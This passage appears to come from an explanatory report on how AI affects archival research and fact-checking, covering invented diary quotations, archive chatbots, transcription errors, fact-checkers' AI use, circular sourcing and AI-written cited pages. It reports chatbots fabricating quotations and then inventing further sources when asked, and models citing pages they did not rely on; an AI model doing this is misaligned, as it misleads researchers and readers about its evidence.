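The first step, asking the researcher where the reference came from, takes one email and may save more time than all the others. If the reference came from a footnote, a failed search should barely reduce the archivist's confidence that the letter exists, so it makes sense to keep looking, whereas it makes sense to stop if the reference came from a chatbot. Asking works only if researchers know and admit where they got the reference. When they don't, archivists have to treat every odd-looking request with more suspicion, and someone with a genuine but obscure reference may get less help than before.

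### A real diary with invented contents

Sometimes the document exists and the chatbot makes up what it contains. *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026) describes a test with the diary of a Japanese schoolgirl, whom Sand calls Setsuko S. Her family printed it privately in 2019, and it is not online. Sand, who teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University, had translated one entry for his students. After finding a puzzling misquotation in a student's paper in spring 2026, he asked three chatbots what Setsuko had written about Saipan, the Pacific island that American forces captured in 1944.

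Gemini Pro described Setsuko as a typist on Saipan during the battle and gave the diary's opening words as "Now begins our cave life". Sand traced the phrase to an unidentified Japanese soldier's diary that popular accounts of the battle often quote. ChatGPT invented several lines of quotation. When Sand asked both for their sources, both invented more. Setsuko was actually in the Japanese countryside, going to school and working in an aircraft factory, and she learned about Saipan from a newspaper.

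DeepSeek answered that it knew of no "widely known public records or verifiable historical sources" on the diary. Sand counts this as correct, and it is by far the most useful of the three answers. But the diary does exist, and a student who concluded from DeepSeek's reply that it didn't would have made the same mistake as one who gives up when a letter isn't in the catalogue.

Sand concludes that invention is fundamental to how these systems work. IH PAN's *From enthusiasm to disappointment and back again* (2026), an article on a Polish historians' site, describes invention as less of a problem than three years earlier but unlikely ever to disappear. These views are compatible, because Sand's question was extremely hard. The chatbots had nothing online to retrieve and plenty of text about the battle to imitate. Archival researchers ask questions like that all the time, so average error rates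 probably understate the risk for them. One question put to three chatbots can't show by how much, and Sand hesitates to generalise.

### Chatbots built into archives

Some archives now offer chatbots that search the archives' digitised documents and cite the ones they use. The European Parliament's archives have Archibot, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, and the National Library of Luxembourg has one called Chat. These chatbots should produce far fewer fabricated references, because each has an index of everything it can cite, and ordinary software could check references against that index.

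Finn and Khosrowi, in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, argue that such tools can still mislead people. Finn works at the University of Luxembourg's centre for digital history, and Khosrowi is a philosopher in Hannover. They think the tools could be very valuable for navigation, or helping people find documents, since a chatbot can bring together papers on one theme that share no keywords. They distinguish this from answering questions about the past, such as "What was the Maastricht Treaty?", a question the European Parliament's archives suggested to users.

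They object to the second use. A historian writing an account of an event checks provenance, chooses sources by a stated criterion, reads the papers around each one, comes across things no search would have returned, and compares the result with other historians' work. A chatbot produces a finished paragraph from a handful of documents, which may lead users to think that the archive is complete and tidy and contains one answer. According to figures quoted by Finn and Khosrowi, the European Parliament's Archibot draws on at most ten documents per question. It takes them from 75,000 quality-checked files, which are 5 percent of a total of 1.5 million that doesn't include unscanned paper.

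Missing context can mislead readers even when a summary is accurate and cites the right document. If an archive had digitised Setsuko's diary, its chatbot might correctly quote her wish to be "no weaker than the Japanese women who made the ultimate sacrifice", with the right date and page. The citation would pass an audit, and the reader could trace the words to the primary source, but would probably conclude that she was a fanatic. Sand gives his students the context that changes this reading. The diary was a school assignment, and a patriotic teacher would have liked that sentence. Her information came from Japanese newspapers, which had exaggerated an American report of mass suicides. Two years later she was working as a nanny for an American family in Tokyo, who grew fond enough of her to help pay for college.

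Some of that context is outside the diary, so even a faithful summary of the diary could not include it. In Hindi's article, Julia Corrin, the university archivist at Carnegie Mellon, similarly calls the placement of two documents near each other "a carrier of information". A letter filed with a lawyer's bills means something different from the same letter filed with family photographs, and a chatbot that retrieves passages one by one loses that difference.

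The argument is weaker against a historian who treats the summary as a lead, since a correct reference to the diary also helps them find and read the rest of it. Keyword searches in digitised newspapers have let scholars skip the surrounding pages for years, and Finn and Khosrowi accept that many of their concerns are old. They reply that chatbots make old misunderstandings worse because they are more opaque and more prone to error than the experts whose work they appear to do. Their evidence is mostly public reaction, such as a LinkedIn comment praising Archibot for making history available unfiltered. This shows that some people misunderstand the tool, but not how many users stop at the summary, which the argument largely depends on.

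Finn and Khosrowi want archives to tell users plainly how many documents an answer draws on and out of how many. They suggest calling the output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer, dropping slogans such as "Ask the EP Archives", and letting researchers download their chats to document how they used the tool. They also want archives to reconsider the question-and-answer format, since a plain list of sources would not seem as complete. This last proposal looks the most promising, because users given only a list have to open a document to find an answer. Most of the other proposals rely on people reading notices, and Finn and Khosrowi doubt how well disclaimers work.

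### Transcription and search

Historians who use AI often want help with reading, and the gains there are large. In May 2025 the historians Mark Humphries and Lianne Leddy introduced Archive Studio, an experimental tool for transcribing and analysing historical documents, on their site *Generative History*. That October, Humphries called a model that Google was testing "nearly perfect" at recognising handwriting. American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?*, which takes the point of view of editors who transcribe manuscripts for publication, describes how software that could read print fairly well had long failed to read old cursive.

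In September 2026, Chloë Farr, Jessica Jack and Jacob Polay started a series on *AI and Collaboration* (2026), a page of the Canadian history site Active History. Jack's contribution is about using a language model to study Saskatchewan's smallest settlements, and Polay's is titled "Can You Read Two Million Pages? An LLM Can Help". At two minutes a page, one person working full-time would need about 33 years to read two million pages. Without machine reading, most of a collection that size usually goes unread.

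How far to trust the result depends on what "nearly perfect" means. The usual measure is the character error rate:

$$\text{character error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of characters in the correct text, and $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of characters that the software got wrong, left out and added, respectively. An error rate of 1 percent means 20 mistakes on a page of 2,000 characters. If the mistakes fell at random, a seven-letter surname would come out right 93 percent of the time ($0.99^7$), and a search for that name would miss about one mention in fifteen.

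The mistakes are unlikely to be random. A language model can use context to guess an ordinary word that it can't read, but context rarely reveals whether a visitor was called Ward or Wood. *Reading for Structure* describes a careful attempt to deal with this. The model was given pages from a handwritten guest register and told to put dates, visitors and places in a table, flagging unclear entries instead of guessing. It still misread some names, and a human editor reviewed the output. Older software often produced nonsense when it failed, so readers could tell something was wrong, but they have no such clue when a model writes "Wood" in place of "Ward".

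A historian who searches two million transcribed pages for a name and finds nothing may conclude that the person isn't there, when the software has misread the name. This risk falls quickly if the person appears several times, but much more slowly if one clerk with bad handwriting wrote every entry.

Translation errors can be just as hard to notice. Finn and Khosrowi warn that a model trained mainly on modern text may impose modern meanings on old documents, and that safety features meant to block offensive content can make translations of historical texts less accurate.

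The University of Washington Department of History's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) objects on different grounds to handing transcription and translation to language models, though it acknowledges that AI has helped with parts of historical research. The committee argues that historians come to know an archive through slow work with documents, and that graduate students who skip this work may never develop the skills to check an automated system. This is a serious worry about training, but it applies less to an experienced historian facing two million pages, who was never going to transcribe them by hand. A department could reasonably require students to transcribe a few hundred pages themselves before using software on the rest.

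AI could also make fabricated references easier to expose. Libraries digitise material faster than they can describe it, according to *Making Hidden Collections Visible*, a case study of a pilot at American University Library that used an AI tool to write descriptions and transcriptions. If archives could list every letter, the search for Mary Ellis would be more like the search for a book. In the earlier example, if the chance of finding a real letter rose from 60 to 95 percent, the chance that a chatbot's reference was genuine after a failed search would fall from 15 to 2 percent. But the catalogue would have to be accurate, and an archive that let a model describe documents without review could add invented details to the records that people use to check chatbots.

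Better search will also change what historians look at. On the blog of FromThePage, a transcription platform, Scott Weingart asks how "the bias of the spotlight of what's searchable" will affect the way people write history. Scanned English letters in a well-funded library will be much easier to find than a privately printed Japanese diary.

### What historians report, and what their association advises

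There is little survey evidence on how many historians rely on AI to find or check sources. The closest is *A dancing bear, a colleague, or a sharpened toolbox* (Ma, Dedema and Cox, 2026), which drew on an international survey of 76 digital humanities scholars and 15 interviews. Information Matters' *Expert colleague or dancing bear* (2026) reports that 62 percent of respondents used AI to brainstorm research questions and 46 percent to write code. Even a random sample of 76 people would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Digital humanities also covers literature, languages and other subjects, and attracts people who already like computers, so historians in general may well use AI less. An earlier survey, *Disclosing Generative AI Use in Digital Humanities Research* (Ma, Zhang and Wisnicki, 2025), found that scholars in the field think it important to disclose AI use but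 seldom do so. If historians do the same, their published footnotes won't show how often a chatbot led them to a source.

Other surveys are about teaching. The American Historical Association (2025) surveyed its members in May and June 2024 and got 148 replies. About 69 percent of respondents had redesigned courses to prevent misuse of AI, and 93 percent wanted guidance on course policies. The Royal Historical Society's *Piloting responsible and effective use of generative AI in undergraduate History Teaching* (2025) describes a small teaching project in which only a third of the history students who responded had used generative AI for university work. Figures like these go out of date quickly. The historian Cameron Blevins, in *Generative AI and History in 2025*, found that what colleagues had known about AI six months earlier was often already wrong.

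The American Historical Association approved its guidance in July 2025. Ruchniewicz, in *AI w edukacji historycznej*, calls it the first document of its kind from a major professional association. The guidance covers teaching. The association's *Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence in History Research and Publications*, which began a two-year term in 2025, is responsible for guidelines on research.

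The American Historical Association's teaching guidance allows students to ask AI for a starter bibliography, provided they check every item and also search elsewhere. The association says it is "never acceptable" to put an AI-generated reference in a footnote without checking the original. Students can check a book at a library, but checking an unscanned letter means travelling to the archive or asking an archivist to look. The Library of Virginia is already planning to limit how long its staff will spend on such requests.

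## What journalists and fact-checkers delegate to AI

Like archivists, journalists and independent fact-checkers have to catch AI errors in limited time, and most of them now use AI in their own work. If it saves them enough time, the argument's fourth premise could be false even while fact-checking organisations lose money and staff.

### Which stages people hand over

The table below follows the usual steps of a fact-check but separates finding claims from choosing which ones to check. It draws mainly on interviews conducted by Warren and colleagues in the summer of 2024 and by Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts for *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (2026).

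| Stage | Work that fact-checkers give to AI | Work that they keep |
|---|---|---|
| Finding claims | Monitoring social media and live debates, transcribing broadcasts | Reviewing what the tools flag, reading tips from the public |
| Choosing claims | Ranking them, finding earlier fact-checks of the same claim | Deciding which to check, often at an editorial meeting |
| Gathering evidence | Translating, summarising long documents, finding passages in them | Getting primary sources, judging their quality, asking experts |
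| Reaching a verdict | A second opinion on whether an image or recording is fake | The verdict itself |
| Writing | Summaries, copy-editing, scripts for video versions | Explaining the evidence, taking responsibility for the text |

Bozkurt and her co-authors spoke to 29 fact-checkers from 28 organisations operating in 41 countries. Some only typed questions into a chatbot, while others had built their own systems or offered the public a fact-checking chatbot. Despite these differences, they described language models as assistants in a process that people run. Their complaints included invented material, uneven performance across languages and difficulty tracing where an answer came from.

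Other studies had similar findings. Wolfe and Mitra (2024), in *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*, interviewed 38 people at 29 organisations and found that they worried about opaque models and scarce resources. Dierickx, Sirén-Heikel and Lindén (2024), in *Outsourcing, Augmenting, or Complicating*, interviewed 17 professionals at four Nordic organisations, some before ChatGPT's launch and some after. The interviewees wanted help with particular tasks rather than a system that did the whole job. Fengler (2026), in *Fact-checking*, reports on a project that compared interviews with the written guidelines of 18 organisations. The interviews were consistent with the guidelines, many of which banned automated production of content.

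This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because it rests on what people said in interviews, and none of the researchers observed fact-checkers at work. A fact-checker who had let a chatbot decide a verdict would be unlikely to tell a researcher, especially if the employer's guidelines forbade it. A Polish director told Warren et al. that colleagues took pride in not using such tools.

The best source for a count of organisations is the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). The network is part of the Poynter Institute in Florida, and its members sign a code of principles. In February 2026 it surveyed them about 2025, and 141 organisations in 71 countries replied, or 77.5 percent of the membership. Most questions received 137 answers.

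Only 5 percent of organisations used no AI in 2025, down from 20 percent in 2024. The most common use was research or information gathering (77 percent), followed by translation (56 percent), producing images, video or audio (37 percent) and writing or editing (31 percent). But only 53 percent had integrated AI into their workflows, while 28 percent had tested tools without adopting them, so some of those that reported using AI for research must have been trying it out.

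"Research", the stage that organisations most often share with AI, is also a broad category. It covers both searching a 400-page report for one table and asking a chatbot what a politician said last month. The second use is how the false Poilievre quotation got into the *New York Times*. Leaving the verdict to a person does not protect against this kind of error, because the bad evidence enters during research, and even a careful person who relies on an invented quotation will reach a bad verdict.

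Six of the ten people Warren and colleagues interviewed had bad experiences using chatbots to find evidence. A Ukrainian journalist's team asked ChatGPT about Ukrainian public figures and got wrong answers. The Polish director found it more useful for asking questions about documents he had uploaded. That is safer because he can check the answers against the originals, although Edwards's experience at Ars Technica suggests that people don't always do so.

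### Easy cases and hard ones

AI may also save time mainly on cases that were already quick to check. For *From Trust to Truth*, Solopova (2025) interviewed fact-checkers, developers and officials in Germany and Ukraine. The fact-checkers found that tools handled the easy cases, which take a person little effort anyway, but failed on most of the difficult ones. VoxUkraine, a Ukrainian organisation with a database of propaganda fact-checks, tried several times to define a task for an AI agent but could not find one it was ready to hand over. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle had spent at least three or four years on a project to detect manipulated media and still could not fully use the result in its routine work. Models have improved a great deal since those interviews, so these particular failures may be out of date.

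People usually reach the verdict without AI, but fake images and recordings are the main exception. Half of the organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge, and fact-checkers often can't tell by looking whether an item is fake. An Indian fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that he had been about 50 percent sure an item was AI-generated and that a detection tool's score made him more confident, so the tool influenced the verdict he reached.

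Several interviewees ran the same file through more than one detector. That helps if the detectors fail on different files. But detectors trained on similar examples may all miss the same fake, and their agreement, like circular sourcing, would then not be independent confirmation.

### What fact-checkers want a tool to show

Warren and colleagues interviewed ten people from five continents to learn what an automated tool would have to explain before fact-checkers would rely on it. Eight worked for fact-checking organisations, and two were freelance investigative journalists who had previously worked for one. No new themes emerged after the eighth interview, which suggests that the list of needs is fairly complete, but it doesn't show how common each need is.

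Most of the fact-checkers wanted to see the evidence first. A tool that judges a video to be fake should give the timestamp where the lips stop matching the sound, so that the fact-checker can check that moment and show it to readers. Several could not interpret the percentages tools gave them. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a bare score of 70 percent would make him more sceptical. He would rather be told that the result was uncertain because the data came from a scientist with a record of retracted papers.

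They also wanted to know how the tool had searched. One tool's explanation was a 20-page academic paper on deep learning. An American journalist who used it welcomed the transparency but could not understand the paper and doubted that other journalists would. She wanted something like a list of the accounts, dates and keywords the tool had covered. Seven of the ten also wanted to know what data developers had trained the tools on, partly because tools did badly with African accents and languages other than English.

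These demands follow from fact-checkers' practice of showing the public how they checked a claim. One Polish fact-checker described directing readers to the exact page of a database so that they could repeat every step. Another avoided paid AI tools because readers couldn't use them to check her work, a demanding standard that can rule out a better tool.

Automated systems also often start from different evidence than fact-checkers do. The fact-checkers wanted court documents, official data and original recordings, and one avoided news articles because the media "will provide interpretation". The research systems that Warren and colleagues reviewed tended to use news stories, Wikipedia and existing fact-checks, which are easier for software to process. When tracing a quotation, the choice of sources matters more than the quality of the explanation. In 1968, a system that consulted only secondary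 sources could have given a clear, replicable explanation for wrongly attributing the line to Voltaire.

The interviewees disagreed about whether an explanation has to describe what happened inside the tool. Some would accept clues that readers could follow, even if those clues didn't match how the software worked. The American journalist worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". Her worry seems justified, given the evidence that models sometimes cite pages they did not rely on. Ordinary software can solve part of the problem by logging the searches a tool ran and the pages it opened, so that nobody needs the model's own account of them. But the log can't show why the model used one page over another.

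### Full Fact's claim monitoring

One of the most established tools helps with the first two stages and leaves the evidence to people. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began experimenting with automation about a decade ago because its staff could no longer follow every broadcast. Nyariki (2025), in *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections*, describes the system, which works roughly like this:

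1. It collects news, social media posts and podcasts, and transcribes radio and video.
2. A language model labels sentences by the type of claim they contain. Full Fact's engineers adapted it in 2019 from BERT, a Google model that classifies text but does not write it, using tens of thousands of examples that people had labelled.
3. The system compares new claims with published fact-checks, and newer generative models help it recognise a debunked claim in different words.
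4. It estimates how much harm a claim could do from how wrong it is, how believable it sounds and how likely it is to make people act.
5. A dashboard groups the claims and links each one to the original clip or post. Users can search by speaker or topic and get an alert when an old falsehood returns.
6. Fact-checkers decide what to investigate and publish.

The link in the fifth step makes this very different from an answer engine, because it sends the user to the moment when someone made the claim, and the user has to watch it. According to News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI*, Full Fact avoids asking AI whether a claim is true because it thinks no model can answer that reliably.

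The system processes more than 300,000 sentences a day, and it can save fact-checkers time even if most of the sentences it flags are false alarms. Suppose 300 of those sentences deserve a check, and the software finds 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 270 worthwhile claims and 2,997 others, so only about 8 percent of the flagged claims would be worth checking. But at ten seconds each, someone could read all the flagged sentences in about nine hours, compared with 833 hours for the whole set. Ranking them by harm would then put some of the most urgent ones at the top. Fact-checkers would have to find the 30 worthwhile claims that the software missed another way.

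Full Fact's real error rates may be better or worse than these invented ones. The public evidence is mostly about how the tools are used. More than 40 organisations in over 30 countries have used them, including during Nigeria's 2023 presidential election. When 25 Arabic-speaking organisations got access, they reported faster monitoring and published more than 200 fact-checks of claims the tools found, according to News Machines. That averages about eight per organisation, but we don't know how many they would have published without the tools.

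A Nigerian journalist who used the live-debate version told Warren and colleagues that it seemed to flag sentences with figures or words such as "highest" and "lowest". If he was right, it would have been much better at catching a wrong unemployment rate than an invented quotation, which may contain neither.

### AI note writers

Social media companies are also trying to expand checking with volunteers and AI. On X, volunteers write Community Notes, short corrections or additions that appear under a post only if contributors with different rating histories agree that they are helpful. In June 2025 X announced AI note writers, language models that draft notes for people to rate. In the United States, Meta has moved from partnerships with professional fact-checkers to a similar system of volunteer notes.

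In *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers about Community Notes. They interviewed the same people for their study of generative AI, so the two articles are not independent evidence. Many of the fact-checkers thought Community Notes was a good idea badly carried out. They complained that notes arrive too late, that nobody knows who writes them, and that notes on divisive subjects often never get the required agreement.

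The fact-checkers thought an AI note writer could draft notes quickly, find existing fact-checks and combine several volunteers' contributions into one text. But they also expected it to invent facts and make mistakes about local politics, and many wanted a person to approve each note. Bozkurt and colleagues cite a small experiment in which people rated AI-combined notes as more helpful than the best existing ones. However, a fluent note could be rated helpful and still be inaccurate.

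Many interviewees favoured having volunteers and AI handle simple, low-stakes claims while professionals investigate the rest. Fact-checkers have an interest in that arrangement because it preserves their role, but it is also a sensible use of scarce experts. Deciding which claims are simple is difficult. Bozkurt and colleagues give misattributed quotations as one example of claims that anyone can verify without expertise.

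Some corrections are easy, usually because somebody else has already done the research. A volunteer can now correct the Voltaire line in a minute by linking to O'Toole's article. But earlier research that Bozkurt and colleagues review found that Community Notes most often cite X itself and Wikipedia, neither of which is a primary source. Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree protects well against partisan notes, but not against mistakes that conservatives and liberals may share, such as believing that Voltaire wrote the sentence.

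### How often journalists use AI, and for what

Journalists in general use AI for checking less than fact-checkers do, but the size of the difference depends on how the survey question is worded. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* has the best sample. It covers 1,004 journalists, surveyed between August and November 2024, and describes them as broadly representative. Radcliffe (2025), in *Journalism in the AI era*, surveyed 221 journalists in more than 70 countries, mostly in the Global South, for the Thomson Reuters Foundation. They were former trainees of the foundation who chose to answer a survey about AI. Cision's *2026 State of the Media Report* (2026) is newer and larger, with 1,899 respondents in 19 markets, but Cision sells software to public relations firms and recruited journalists through its own databases.

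| Survey | Date | How often respondents use AI | Use for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | Late 2024 | 56% at least weekly | 12% at least monthly, for fact-checking, verification or assessing sources |
| Radcliffe | Late 2024 | 80% of AI users at least weekly | 38% of AI users, for fact-checking |
| Cision | Early 2026 | 79% at some point in the past year | 43% in the past year, for research or fact-checking |

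In the British survey, most weekly users were not using AI to verify anything. The most common tasks were transcription or captioning (49 percent at least monthly), translation (33 percent) and grammar checking or copy-editing (30 percent), followed by story research (22 percent). The institute also counted simple rule-based automation as AI, so a reporter who used only transcription software every week would count towards the 56 percent.

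Radcliffe's figure of 38 percent is about three times the British figure for checking, but the real gap is probably smaller. His percentages for tasks seem to be based on about 170 AI users, so the share of all 221 respondents would be about 29 percent. His figure could also include people who had tried AI for fact-checking only once, whereas the British figure requires monthly use. And people who volunteer for a survey about AI are likely to use it more. Cision's 43 percent isn't comparable with either figure because it combines fact-checking and research.

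The growth in journalists' use of AI is easier to believe than the estimates of how many use it. The share of Cision's respondents who used no generative AI fell from 33 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, according to Radio Ink's *Cuts Nearly Match Misinformation as Journalists' Top Challenge* (2026). Some of that drop could reflect a change in the mix of countries surveyed, since journalists in Asia use AI much more than those in North America. But in North America alone, the share of non-users fell from 49 percent to somewhat more than a third.

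Even when journalists answer honestly, the amount of AI use they report depends on how the question is worded. Journalists reported less use when the Reuters Institute asked how often they worked with AI than when it showed them a list of 31 tasks. In the results by gender, which appear to come from the simpler question, 36 percent of men and 30 percent of women used AI weekly, far below the 56 percent found with the list. The list probably reminded people of software they had stopped thinking of as AI. Story research ranked fourth among the tasks journalists used AI for themselves but only eighth among those they saw at their main outlet. The institute suggests that some may not feel comfortable telling colleagues about their AI use. An editor who doesn't know that a reporter found a quotation with AI has less reason to ask for the recording.

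### Whether checking capacity is growing

The number of fact-checking projects is falling slowly. The Duke Reporters' Lab, which has counted them since 2014, found 10 new projects in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). The total fell from a peak of 464 in 2024 to 441 at the end of 2025 and 437 on 1 June 2026. That is 6 percent below the peak, but still more than twice the total of about 180 at the end of 2016.

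The number of fact-checking projects doesn't measure capacity, because projects vary too much in size. The *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column, which ended after its writer Glenn Kessler took a buyout, counts as one loss, as would the closure of a company with many employees. Staffing figures are more informative. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 38 percent of organisations cut full-time staff in 2025 and 23 percent added staff. A year earlier, 15 percent had cut staff and 43 percent had added staff. The survey understates the losses, because organisations that closed did not answer it. It also doesn't give the number of jobs lost, and organisations with more than ten employees made up a larger share of respondents than the year before.

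Fewer people could still check more claims if AI saved them enough time. Let $f$ be the share of working time that goes on tasks a team gives to AI, $k$ how many times faster AI makes those tasks, and $c$ the time spent checking its output, as a share of the original total. Output per person then changes by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k + c}$$

If AI makes 40 percent of a fact-checking team's work four times faster, and checking the AI's work takes 10 percent of the original total time, output rises by 25 percent, and the team could lose a fifth of its staff without publishing less. If checking takes 30 percent, the gain disappears. Even instant, flawless AI could raise output by only two-thirds, because fact-checkers insist on doing the other 60 percent of the work themselves.

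Nobody has measured these quantities across the profession. The British survey contains one hint about $c$. Frequent AI users were more likely than others to feel they spent too much time on low-level tasks, which could include checking AI output. It is equally possible that people with a lot of low-level work turn to AI for help, and the institute could not tell which explanation was right.

Fact-checkers also covered fewer subjects in 2025, although more of them were using AI. The share of organisations checking claims fell for every topic, including climate science (from 75 to 56 percent) and history (from 60 to 40 percent). This doesn't prove that output fell, because an organisation could have published more articles on fewer topics, but AI tools do not seem to have made up for the profession's losses. Although 62 percent of organisations reported growing audiences, audience growth is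 a poor guide to output, because one popular video can reach more people than 20 articles.

The money troubles have several causes besides AI. In 2025, 45 percent of organisations lost revenue, and 76 percent described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. Meta announced in January 2025 that it was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States, and the programme's average share of organisations' revenue worldwide fell from 45.5 to 34.3 percent. TikTok's share fell from 11.9 to 5.1 percent. These shares are approximate, since the averages for all sources add up to about 128 percent. The end of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, also reduced media funding in many countries. Google withdrew its support from Full Fact, worth more than £1 million the year before, and Full Fact's chief executive attributed the decision partly to a wish to please the American government.

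AI may have contributed too. Angie Drobnic Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told its 2026 conference that AI-generated summaries had undercut fact-checkers' business models (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*). Readers who get the verdict from a summary have less reason to visit the fact-checker's site. But apart from grants and Meta, no source of revenue averaged more than 14 percent of the total, so lost visits probably explain little of the fall in 2025. The timing doesn't fit well either, because Ryan's figures show that growth in the number of projects slowed sharply in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only that November. Better citations in AI answers would not have kept the Irish site Logically Facts open after it lost its revenue from Meta and TikTok.

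For independent fact-checkers, the fourth premise looks right about the number of organisations and probably about staff. It is much less clear how much of their work consists of catching answer engines' mistakes. When asked where the falsehoods they dealt with came from, they most often named Meta's platforms (78 percent), X (60 percent) and TikTok (59 percent). We also don't know whether they check fewer claims than before. Since almost all of them publish their fact-checks free of charge, a researcher could find out fairly easily by counting how many each organisation produced before and after it adopted AI.

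## When cited sources are AI-written or have disappeared

Fact-checkers compare claims with published sources, and AI now writes some of those sources. The argument's fifth premise is that later writers and AI systems cite the errors that slip past professional checks. An error repeated this way looks better supported because more pages agree with it. How strongly that agreement counts as evidence depends on where each page got the claim.

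### Why three copies are not three sources

Two sources for a claim are independent if neither took it from the other and they did not both take it from a third. If the claim is false, an error in one independent source does not make an error in the other more likely.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. Suppose also that a page on the subject would state it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 30 percent of the time if it were false. Bayes' rule gives the effect of finding such a page:

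$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{page states the claim} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{page states the claim} \mid \text{false})}$$

The fraction is 0.9/0.3, so each independent page triples the odds. A page that copies the claim without checking would state it whether or not it was true, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

| What the searcher finds | Odds that the claim is true | Chance |
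|---|---|---|
| One page | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| That page and two unchecked copies | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| That page and two copies by people who would catch one false claim in ten | 3.7 to 1 | 79% |
| Three independent pages | 27 to 1 | 96% |

An answer that cited the first page and both copies would get full marks for citation precision, since all three support the statement.

Large-scale copying is easy to find. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its AI model Grok. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a Cornell study, traced 56 percent of the articles it collected to Wikipedia. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, found that Grokipedia's "Monday" article was a 96 percent match for Wikipedia's but left out its 22 references. Anyone who looks up Monday in both encyclopedias has effectively consulted one source, and a reader who uses only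 Grokipedia has no references to check.

### Circular sourcing before chatbots

The Voltaire misquotation showed how reference books can seem to confirm each other when they all rely on one mistake. In circular sourcing, the page that started the error can also cite its own copies as proof.

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark". He had made the name up. Eric Randall told the story in the *New Yorker* in 2014. By then the name had appeared in the *Independent*, the *Daily Mail* and a book from the University of Chicago Press, and Wikipedia's article cited a 2010 *Telegraph* story for it. A reader who checked that footnote would have found a national newspaper that fully supported the claim. People could tell that Breves's edit came first because Wikipedia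 keeps a dated record of every edit.

The librarian Aaron Tay argues in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that "ghost references", or citations of papers that do not exist, appeared long before language models. He discusses one nonexistent paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar and was attributed to real researchers who had written on similar subjects. Tay suspects that most people who heard about it blamed a chatbot.

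### The "Synthetic Sources?" audit

AI could speed all this up if answer engines often cite pages that AI wrote. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) of Northwestern University tested how often this happens. The researchers put 712 questions in English to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their public websites. The questions came from users of other AI search tools and covered the environment (280), health (257) and politics (175). The researchers left out questions specific to countries other than the United States.

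The 2,848 answers linked to 26,266 different pages. Software could extract the text of 19,154 of them, or 73 percent. The researchers ran each text through Pangram, a program trained to tell human and AI writing apart. It rated 3,056 of the texts, or 16 percent, as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The researchers did not count another 283 that it rated "possibly" AI.

AI-written pages made up 27.8 percent of Copilot's citations, 14.7 percent of Gemini's, 9.4 percent of Perplexity's and 7.3 percent of ChatGPT's. These shares can't be compared directly with the 16 percent, because their totals seem to include pages the software couldn't read, which lowers the shares. ChatGPT's 7.3 percent, for example, is 765 flagged pages out of all 10,453 it cited. By the paper's own counts, health was the topic with the highest proportion, at 16.3 percent of cited pages, although the paper names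 the environment, which had 13.3 percent.

How good was the detector? Allaham and Diakopoulos first gave Pangram 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 that they had generated with recent models, and it classified all 400 correctly. They then took 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. Pangram missed 31 percent of these. If it misses that share of AI-written pages everywhere and never raises a false alarm, the true figure for the cited pages is

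$$\frac{0.16}{1 - 0.31} \approx 0.23$$

That could be too high, since nobody confirmed that AI wrote all 105 articles. False alarms are also possible. Finding none in 200 texts can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 1.5 percent, and texts from before 2022 include no human writing polished by a chatbot, which is probably the hardest kind to classify.

The result may depend a good deal on human writing that was polished with AI. Some of the flagged pages are on PubMed Central, the American government's archive of medical papers, where researchers may have done the work themselves and used AI to improve their English. The audit checked whether pages were AI-written, but not whether they were accurate. It also didn't compare the engines with ordinary search. If a Google search on the same 712 questions returned the same share of AI-written pages, the engines would only be reflecting what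 is on the web.

The spread of the AI-written pages is more worrying than their number. The 25 most-cited websites contained only 2.9 percent of them. The rest were scattered across more than 1,700 sites, most with only one or two flagged pages, so a checker is unlikely to know how reliable any given site is. Factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool", had 28. When an engine cites one of these pages, a reader who clicks through to check the answer finds more AI-written text.

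### Experts who do not exist

False material can also enter through the press, and answer engines then find it on sites with good reputations. *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, 2026) reports that news outlets had quoted "Dr Eleni Nicolaou" more than 30 times in recent months. She was supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus and the resident expert of a website that sells paint-by-numbers kits. All her online profiles led back to that website, and Press Gazette could not verify that she exists. Its analysis suggested that AI had generated her photograph and much of her commentary.

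Reporters find people like her through services such as Qwoted, where they post questions and publicists send replies from experts. In *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (2026), Waugh reported that Qwoted had banned hundreds of agencies, executives and supposed experts. Some appeared not to exist, while others used AI to write their replies or commented on subjects they knew nothing about. The usual motive is to raise a shop's ranking on Google, since articles often link to a quoted expert's employer and links from well-known news sites improve its ranking.

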